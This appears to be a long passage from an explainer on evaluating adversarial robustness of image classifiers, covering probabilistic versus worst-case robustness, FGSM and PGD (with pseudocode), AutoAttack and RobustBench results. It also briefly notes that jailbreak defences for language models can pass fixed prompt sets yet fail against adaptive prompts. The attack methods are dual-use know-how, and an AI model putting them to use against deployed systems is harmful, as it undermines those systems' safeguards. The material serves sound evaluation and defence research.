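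The gap is smaller when a few features dominate. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* that uniform ℓ∞ noise must be larger than the smallest fooling perturbation to fool a classifier, by a factor of about the ℓ1 norm of the weights divided by their ℓ2 norm. This ratio is √n for equal weights and 1 for a classifier that uses a single feature. It is only 1.6 for the toy classifier, whose weights are 2, −1 and 1, which is why random noise fooled it so often. They extend the result to neural networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the data.

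*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an intermediate case, in which the attacker can search for the worst perturbation, but only among combinations of k randomly chosen directions. In ℓ2, this attacker needs a perturbation about √(n/k) times as large as the smallest one that fools the classifier, where n is the input dimension. With 31 random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the factor is about 10, compared with about 55 for noise in a single random direction.

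Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in the other direction, to predict adversarial examples from errors on noisy images. If a linear classifier has an error rate μ on copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For example, if the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the predicted distance to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. Ford and colleagues estimated the error rate and the distance to the nearest error for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and found that the distance was close to this prediction for most images. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

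The formula also shows why a very low error rate under noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. Even at an error rate of one in a billion, the nearest error is only 0.6 away. Randomised smoothing uses the same relationship to certify robustness.

### Training on noise

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a control experiment to see whether training on random noise protects against FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. They trained MNIST networks of the same type in different ways and attacked them with ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues found these error rates on the attacked images:

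- Ordinary training: 89.4%
- Training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel: 86.2%
- Training with uniform noise between −ε and ε: 90.4%
- Adversarial training with FGSM: 17.9%

Training with noise made almost no difference. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that noise often leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it, so the network rarely trains on a harder image.

Later networks trained on noise did what their training rewarded and no more. Wang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of about 8/255. It was 92.4% accurate under that noise and 0.2% accurate under a PGD attack with the same budget. Robey and colleagues compared their own method with others on CIFAR-10, also at 8/255:

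| Training method | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Probabilistic accuracy, ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

The method performs best of the three when up to 1% of perturbations are allowed to cause errors, but worst under attack. A model can therefore be correct on at least 99% of the ball around most images even though an attacker can find an error in nearly every ball.

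PRBench seems to contradict this ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually more than methods designed for that purpose do. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, with noise of radius 0.03 (about 8/255), a PGD-trained network scored 99.6%, a noise-trained one 99.1% and an ordinary one 97.6%.

These scores cover only the images that each model classifies correctly without noise. The PGD-trained network misclassified 16% of clean images, and the noise-trained one 6%. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly both with and without noise. That share is about 84% for the PGD-trained network and 93% for the noise-trained one.

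Zhang and colleagues defend excluding misclassified images by arguing that a model deserves no credit for being "robustly wrong", and they consider it inconsistent of Robey and colleagues to include them. But Robey and colleagues compare each prediction with the true label, so a wrong answer that survives the noise already counts as a failure, and excluding the image removes that penalty.

Adversarial training helps more as the noise grows. At radius 0.12, the same calculation gives 80% for the PGD-trained network and 66% for the network trained on uniform noise. But a network trained on Gaussian noise also reaches 80%, so adversarial training isn't clearly better even at this radius.

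Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) also tried to combine the two aims in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They generate adversarial examples by a partly random search and give less weight to the most extreme ones during training. Compared with PGD training of the same CIFAR-10 network, their method raised probabilistic robustness from 95.3% to 95.5% at the smallest noise scale they tested and from 77.0% to 80.6% at the largest. However, accuracy under PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%, which is a serious drawback unless attacks are unlikely.

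### Accidents and attackers

The main argument for random perturbations is that many real disturbances don't come from an attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made by imperfect equipment. One network might resist every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans but often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. Wang and colleagues would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if its worst-case accuracy is lower.

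Robey and colleagues add that a few rare perturbations may account for most of the error added by requiring worst-case robustness. They prove this for two classes that follow normal distributions with different centres. For any fixed nonzero tolerance, the gap between the best probabilistic error of a linear classifier and the lowest possible ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of features n grows, but with zero tolerance it does not shrink. Random changes to many features mostly cancel, so they hardly move an input towards the other class. However, in *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) found geometric flaws in the original formulation of probabilistically robust learning and proposed a corrected version.

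Average-case robustness is also much easier to measure. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough, whereas no such method works for the worst case. Wang and colleagues found that one noisy copy per image is often enough, because estimation errors for individual images cancel across a large dataset. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the average is at most half a percentage point.

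Tolerances require more samples because the tester has to estimate a failure rate for each input. If a tester draws 100 perturbations per image and allows one failure, an image with a true failure rate of 2% will pass about 40% of the time. For much rarer failures, Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a failure that requires nine steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, has a probability of one in a billion, but sampling can estimate the probability of each step.

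Average-case and probabilistic robustness don't help against an attacker, who doesn't draw perturbations at random. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks wherever somebody benefits from a system's mistakes. They also defend worst-case testing for systems that face only accidents, because unforeseen randomness is unlikely to cause a failure that a powerful attacker can't. That is a good reason to prefer a model that passes a worst-case test, but current image classifiers rarely pass one on every input. The choice is usually between models that fail on different inputs, and the measure used to compare them should depend on the likely source of perturbations. Averaging over perturbations or tolerating a small share of failures is reasonable for scanner noise, but a spam filter faces attackers and needs a worst-case measure.

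### Averages over inputs

Averaging over perturbations is a separate choice from averaging over inputs. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) also uses the term "probabilistic robustness", but it requires a network to be robust with at least a chosen probability over inputs drawn from the data. Worst-case accuracy is likewise a mean over test inputs, so a score of 90% does not measure how small a change can fool the model on the most fragile inputs.

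Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, designed an audit to expose such inputs. Canaries are examples that an auditor plants in the training data, a technique from research on privacy. On CIFAR-10, the audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on the original data. For each training image, use the gradient to estimate how far an allowed perturbation could reduce the true label's lead over the runner-up.
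2. Select the 1% of images with the lowest estimates and change their labels to the runner-up.
3. Train a defended model on the altered data, and keep the canaries to which it gives the false label.
4. Use PGD to search for a small perturbation that makes the model return the true label. If the search succeeds, the canary counts as recovered.

Jung and Szyller tested PGD adversarial training and two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES, with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they measured how often an attack could turn correctly classified ordinary images into a chosen wrong class:

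| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

For PGD adversarial training, half the budget was enough to recover 61% of the canaries. The three defences differ by only three percentage points in accuracy under attack but by 27 in canary recovery.

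They also audited certified defences. Randomised smoothing gave much weaker guarantees for canaries, with a mean certified radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images. The search never recovered a canary within its certified radius, so the certificates held.

The canaries are unusual inputs, so the audit is limited as evidence about a deployed model. They carry false labels that conflict with the labels of similar images, so a perturbation that changes the model's learned answer on a canary corrects a mistake. With TRADES, PGD recovered 54% of canaries even when Jung and Szyller chose the images at random, while it succeeded on 39% of ordinary images. The false labels may therefore explain much of the gap between canaries and ordinary images, and the selection of fragile images only part of it. The random canaries are a weak comparison, though, because the model learned only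 23% of them, compared with 98% of the selected ones.

An evaluator interested in fragile inputs in ordinary data can measure the smallest distance each test input must move to fool the model, then report a low percentile of these distances, such as the 5th. This requires no false labels or retraining, but misclassified inputs have a distance of zero, so the evaluator has to exclude them or choose a percentile above the model's clean error rate.

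## Accuracy under a chosen attack

Finding the worst point in a norm ball usually takes too much computation, so most papers report the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack perturbs them. This accuracy depends only on the one point that the attack returns for each input, while adversarial risk depends on the highest loss anywhere in the ball.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave names to the measured quantity and to the error in it. If a(x) is the altered input that an attack produces from x, then

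Surrogate risk = E[ loss(a(x), y) ]

Obscurity = adversarial risk − surrogate risk

If the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the surrogate risk is one minus accuracy under attack. Obscurity is then the share of inputs for which the attack fails even though some point in the input's ball fools the model.

For the three-pixel image, the highest loss in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is 0.798. A weak attack that only brightens the second pixel by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.644, but the classifier still labels the image correctly. On this image, the obscurity is 0.154 with the logarithmic loss and 1 with the 0-or-1 loss.

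Accuracy under an attack that stays inside the ball is at least as high as worst-case accuracy on the same test set, because the model looks more robust than it is whenever the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists. Using a larger test set does not remove this bias, whereas the error in ordinary test accuracy comes from a random test set happening to be easy or hard, and averages out as the set grows.

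Adding test images reduces the sampling error but not the obscurity. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes robustness tests on 1,024 images, for which the standard error can reach 1.6 percentage points.

Nobody can compute obscurity directly, since that would require knowing the adversarial risk, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. If accuracy is 75% under one attack and 10% under another, the obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues also suggest asking, without running an experiment, whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. They call a model transparent if some efficient attack leaves little obscurity, and they advise researchers to design transparent defences. Without transparency, a high score could come from either a strong defence or a weak attack.

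### Projected gradient descent

PGD is the usual attack for such tests. In the ℓ∞ norm it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back onto the ball. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
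4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the input as fooled if any run makes the model err.

One step can be written as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ) )

where Π is the projection. FGSM takes a single step of size ε from x itself.

If PGD attacks the toy image with ε = 0.1, α = 0.025 and a random start at (0.25, 0.45, 0.85), z starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.1 in each of the first two steps. The third pixel is then at 0.8, the lowest value in the ball. The projection keeps it there, so each later step lowers z by only 0.075. The fourth step makes z negative, which changes the answer to B. After six steps the attack reaches (0.1, 0.6, 0.8), the worst point in the ball. FGSM reaches the same point in one step because a linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network the signs can change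 along the way, and PGD recomputes them at every step.

PGD can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss although a higher loss exists elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss, and there were no outliers. The researchers could not rule out isolated higher maxima, but they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

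Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that standard PGD is weakened by its fixed step size and its usual loss function. They developed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs, and compared it with several fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. Average accuracy was 54.8% under the strongest fixed-step version and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. It fell to 48.5% when they also replaced the loss. Adjusting the step size alone lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is broadly consistent with the conjecture, but replacing the loss lowered it by a further 5.5 points.

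The usual loss fails when a model is extremely confident, because the loss's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. Suppose the true label's score is 2 higher than that of the only other label, so p is 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 20 changes no prediction, but 1 − p falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which a computer normally rounds to zero. This form of gradient masking leaves PGD with no direction to follow, although every adversarial example still exists.

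Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. The network's clean accuracy was 81.3%, and Auto-PGD with the usual loss lowered it only to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. They replaced the usual loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this ratio.

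### Early defences under stronger attacks

Uesato and colleagues had already shown how large obscurity can be. They rebuilt five defences, tested each with an attack like the one in its original paper, and then used a stronger attack with the same ℓ∞ budget. These are the results from 2018:

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
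| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just below 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | below 1% |
| Trained denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more like the training data before the network classifies it. Gradients vanish through this long procedure, so the strongest attack in the original evaluation ran FGSM on the undefended network and transferred the perturbed images. Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, which needs no gradients. It shifts each pixel up or down at random, compares the model's output with the output for the opposite shift, and averages many comparisons to estimate which direction is harmful. SPSA defeated both PixelDefend and JPEG compression, a defense with no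 usable gradient.

The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defence. Its published white-box test used adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. The denoiser was a neural network with ordinary gradients, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the whole system. To attack random resizing and padding, they followed the average gradient over many random choices.

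Adversarial training was the only one of the five that held up. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on just 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence far from conclusive, and later attacks did find slightly more errors. Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network under attack from the reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

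### AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues' guidelines of 2019 told researchers how to test defences properly, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could overstate robustness. They therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves nobody any settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
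- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which aims at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, and also tries nine target labels.
- Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps the ones that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, since a single misclassified point in the ball shows that the model isn't robust there. The attacks also fail on different inputs. One CIFAR-10 network used k-winners-take-all, which passes on only the strongest signals in each layer. Its clean accuracy was 79.3%. Under the four attacks, in the order above, its accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%, so FAB fooled it on no images. Combining the attacks input by input gave 18.5%, lower than any single attack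 and well below the 52.4% the developers had reported.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the accuracy was 0.03 points higher. None of AutoAttack's component attacks would have been reliable alone. The most reliable was the DLR attack, which was never more than 12 points behind the best individual attack on the same model. Each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

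### Upper and lower limits for one model

An evaluator might perturb 100 inputs using an ensemble of attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and count how many the model still classifies correctly.

| Test | Inputs correct |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90 |
| FGSM | 70 |
| PGD | 50 |
| Ensemble, all attacks survived | 47 |
| Correct and certified | 30 |

The model's worst-case accuracy lies between 30% and 47%. For 30 of the 100 inputs, a proof shows that no allowed perturbation causes an error. Another 53 count as errors, because the model misclassified 10 without an attack and the ensemble caused errors on 43 more. The remaining 17 are unresolved, since no attack has succeeded and no proof exists. A better attack could lower the upper limit, and a better certification method could raise the lower one.

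The same table gives bounds on the obscurity to each attack. Obscurity to FGSM is between 23 percentage points (70 − 47) and 40 (70 − 30), obscurity to PGD is between 3 and 20, and obscurity to the ensemble is between 0 and 17.

PGD fooled the model on 40 inputs and FGSM on only 20, but PGD may have failed on some of those 20 because it starts from a different point and may stop at a different local maximum. If FGSM fooled the model on two inputs where PGD failed, the model classified only 48 inputs correctly under both attacks, compared with 50 under PGD alone. PGD is guaranteed to match or beat FGSM on every input only if the evaluator keeps whichever result is worse for the model each time.

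Carlini and colleagues recommend this input-by-input reporting for any set of attacks. It also prevents the unhelpful conclusion that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows this practice. It counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly both without an attack and under each of FGSM, two versions of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Including the unaltered image matters because an attack occasionally turns a wrong answer into the right one.

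For some models, the lower and upper limits on robust accuracy nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. Their developers trained both networks to be easy to verify. The CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of only 44.7%. For large adversarially trained networks, which are hard to certify, the lower limit is often unknown.

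### Attack success rate

Many papers on attacks report a success rate instead of an accuracy, and its value depends on which inputs they count. In the example above, PGD turned 40 correct answers into wrong ones. Four figures are possible:

- 44%, if the denominator is the 90 inputs that the model first classified correctly.
- 40%, if the denominator is all 100 inputs.
- 50%, if every wrong answer after the attack counts as a success, including the 10 that were wrong from the start.
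- 46%, if every changed prediction counts and the attack also changed six of the 10 answers that were already wrong.

Djilani and colleagues use the changed-prediction version so that a model's ordinary mistakes don't affect the comparison. They point out that this rate equals one minus accuracy under attack for a model with 100% clean accuracy. The two can differ for other models. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ even on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input.

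When the denominator is the correctly classified inputs, and clean errors still count as errors after the attack, the conversion is

Accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

A model with 95% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 45% has 52% accuracy under attack. Another with 75% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 35% has 49%. The second model resists the attack better on the clean inputs it gets right, but the first gets more inputs right under attack, which the success rates alone don't show.

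### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench lists AutoAttack accuracy beside the best known value, which is lower if another attack has done more damage. It ranks models by the best known value. Four of its CIFAR-10 entries, at about 8/255 in ℓ∞, show how far the two can differ:

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
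| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 16 | Neural ODE network | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 94 | k-winners-take-all network | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The highest AutoAttack accuracy is 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the model that reached it the most robust. The leaderboard ranks that model second because another attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The model uses MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained network, and the attackers replaced that operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. MeanSparse had appeared to help under AutoAttack, but by this measure it made the network slightly worse. The best known values are only upper limits on robust accuracy, so a gap of 0.6 percentage points doesn't settle which network is more robust.

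Bunzel counted 98 defended models on this part of the leaderboard in July 2026, none published after 2024. The top entry scores 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, so adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2018, even if both figures are somewhat too high.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because someone may yet discover a more powerful attack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a survey of evaluation methods, cites an attack that has already beaten AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. Carlini and colleagues consider the most important test to be an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence after studying how it works. A fixed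 set of attacks makes results comparable, but a defence can have weaknesses that the designers of those attacks did not foresee.

The same measurement problem affects language models. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers often test defences against them with a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. A defence can block all of these and still fail against prompts that an attacker writes specifically for it.

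### How attack settings change the result

Papers also report accuracy under PGD alone, with their own choice of steps, step size and restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) warns that such results are particularly sensitive to these settings. That study used 20 steps of ε/4 and three random starts, keeping the worst result for each image.

More steps often change less than a different attack does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, which had a clean accuracy of 83.7%:

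| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 52.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 45.9% |
| Auto-PGD | 44.4% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 43.6% |

Quadrupling the number of PGD steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Switching from PGD to BETA, another iterative attack, lowered it by 3.1 points at the same number of steps. The gap between attacks can be larger for networks trained on single-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack for one such method. This 8.9-point difference is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new defences.

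Even small departures from a standard test can matter near the top of a leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of AutoAttack and uses a fixed quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. Leaving out an attack can only raise the score, but the smaller sample could raise or lower it. With 2,500 images, the standard error is nearly one percentage point, so the sample alone could explain the difference.

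Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first run was too short. They also advise trying an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it succeeds more often than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. In Durgule's experiments the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step, which Durgule took as a sign that 20 steps were enough. But the loss can level off before it reaches the highest value an attack could find. In Croce and Hein's tests, fixed-step PGD levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached on the same networks.

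## How FGSM accuracy is computed

FGSM accuracy is accuracy under an attack that computes one gradient per input and takes one step. The attack approximates the loss near the input as linear, because the worst perturbation of a linear function is easy to calculate.

### Deriving the attack

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, with one slope gᵢ for each of the n features. For a small perturbation δ,

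loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

In an ℓ∞ ball, every δᵢ may be anything between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which makes the term equal to ε|gᵢ|. The attack and its predicted effect are therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Predicted rise in loss = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

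where sign(g) replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as a pixel with a large one.

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, also derives an ℓ2 version. When the budget limits the straight-line length of δ, the best perturbation points along the gradient itself:

x′ = x + ε · g/‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is then ε‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Because the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, an attacker with an ℓ1 limit puts the whole perturbation on the pixel with the steepest slope.

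The accuracy of these predictions depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation. The appendix to *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) bounds the approximation error for a loss whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance. The standard form of this bound is L/2 times the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared size of about 3, so the error can be as large as about 1.5L. Whether that matters depends on how sharply the network's loss curves.

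### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the worst point in the ball exactly. For example, suppose the weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the input is x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), whose true label is positive. The classifier predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, and here the score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to x is (−0.71, 0.35, −0.18), so FGSM lowers the first and third features and raises the second.

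| ε | Perturbed input | Score | Answer | Loss, linear estimate | Loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.6 | positive | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.25 | positive | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | −0.1 | negative | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The estimated loss is slightly too low because the logistic loss is curved. The perturbation still maximizes the loss within the ball, since the loss depends only on the score and rises as the score falls. Because the score is linear, no perturbation in the ball can lower it by more than ε‖w‖₁ = 3.5ε. The predicted class therefore changes at ε = 0.6/3.5, or about 0.171, which is the input's smallest fooling distance in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 the distance is 0.6/‖w‖₂, or about 0.262.

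For a linear binary classifier, FGSM accuracy on a test set equals worst-case accuracy. Both are the share of inputs whose score is on the correct side of zero by more than ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which is such a classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, so its worst-case accuracy over the ℓ∞ ball of that radius was 1%.

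With three or more labels, FGSM can miss an error even when every score is linear. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0.5. The true label A always scores 0, B scores 4x − 3, and C scores 0.4 − x. At x = 0.5 the scores are 0, −1 and −0.1, so the model predicts A. B's score is so steep that the gradient of the usual loss is positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.15 raises x to 0.65. The scores become 0, −0.4 and −0.25, and the model still predicts A. Lowering x to 0.35 would have raised C's score to 0.05 and caused an error.

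FGSM reached the highest loss in this ball, 0.90, compared with 0.81 at x = 0.35. But with several labels, the point with the highest loss isn't necessarily misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class at once.

### The test-set procedure

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, gives a complete program for measuring FGSM accuracy on MNIST. In outline it does the following:

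```
put the model in evaluation mode
correct = 0
for each test input x with true label y:
    if the model's answer on x is not y:
        skip to the next input
    g = gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x
    x' = x + ε · sign(g)
    move any pixel of x' outside [0, 1] back to the nearest limit
    if the model's answer on x' is y:
        correct = correct + 1
FGSM accuracy = correct / number of test inputs
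```

The evaluation does not attack inputs that the model already misclassifies, but it keeps them in the denominator, so they count as errors. Each remaining input requires one gradient computation and one extra prediction. A 40-step PGD attack requires roughly 40 times as much computation.

Inkawhich ran the program on a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) and got these results on the 10,000 test digits:

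| ε | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% |
| 0.05 | 96.05% |
| 0.1 | 87.43% |
| 0.15 | 71.08% |
| 0.2 | 48.59% |
| 0.25 | 27.18% |
| 0.3 | 14.11% |

### Settings that change the score

The value of ε means little without the scale of the pixels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give ε on a scale from 0 to 255, so their ε = 8 is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many programs normalise images before passing them to the network, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Inkawhich reverses the normalisation, adds the perturbation, and then normalises again. For these MNIST images the standard deviation is 0.3081, so an evaluator who mistakenly added 0.3 to the normalised values would change the original pixels by only 0.09. The reported accuracy would then be close to the 87% in the table for ε = 0.1, not the 14% for ε = 0.3.

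Software libraries also differ in how they scale the perturbation. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* multiplies it by the width of the allowed pixel range. If pixels run from −1 to 1, a setting of 0.1 changes each one by 0.2.

Clipping, which returns pixels to the valid range, usually weakens the attack. In the three-feature example with ε = 0.25, FGSM would push the third feature to −0.05. Clipping returns it to zero, which changes the score from −0.275 to −0.25. The effect can be much larger on MNIST, where most pixels are near 0 or 1 and clipping cancels any push beyond those limits. Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a widely used attack library that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. Without clipping, some perturbed inputs are not valid images.

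The loss can be computed with either the true label or the model's predicted label. The two are the same for every input that the model gets right, so the choice makes no difference in the procedure above. It matters when an evaluator also attacks inputs that the model gets wrong. On those inputs, using the true label pushes the prediction further from the truth, to first order, while using the predicted label pushes it away from the mistake and may correct it. CleverHans includes code that uses the model's predictions as labels. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using predicted labels because a model trained on FGSM examples can learn to recognise the true label from the perturbation.

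When there are more than two labels, the choice of loss affects the step's direction. Chan derives FGSM with a loss based on the gap between two scores instead of the logarithm of a probability. In the three-label example, C is the wrong label with the highest score, so a loss equal to the highest wrong score minus the true label's score would not depend on the other wrong label. FGSM would then lower x and find the error that it missed with the usual loss.

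Kurakin and colleagues also tested a one-step attack that lowers the loss for the label the model considers least likely. An ordinary ImageNet network was wrong on 69% to 73% of images under this attack at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They report error rates of 63% to 69% for FGSM at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

Evaluation mode matters for networks with layers that behave differently during training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. If dropout stays on during the test, the network may make random mistakes unrelated to the attack, and the neurons used to compute the gradient differ from those used to classify the perturbed image.

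FGSM accuracy also depends on the denominator, as attack success rates do. Counting only the inputs that the MNIST network first classified correctly raises its score at ε = 0.3 only from 14.1% to 14.2%, because the network got just 88 unaltered digits wrong. The same change would raise the score of a model with 75% clean accuracy and 45% FGSM accuracy to 60%. If an evaluator instead attacks every input and counts all correct answers afterwards, FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy. The procedure above prevents this by skipping inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

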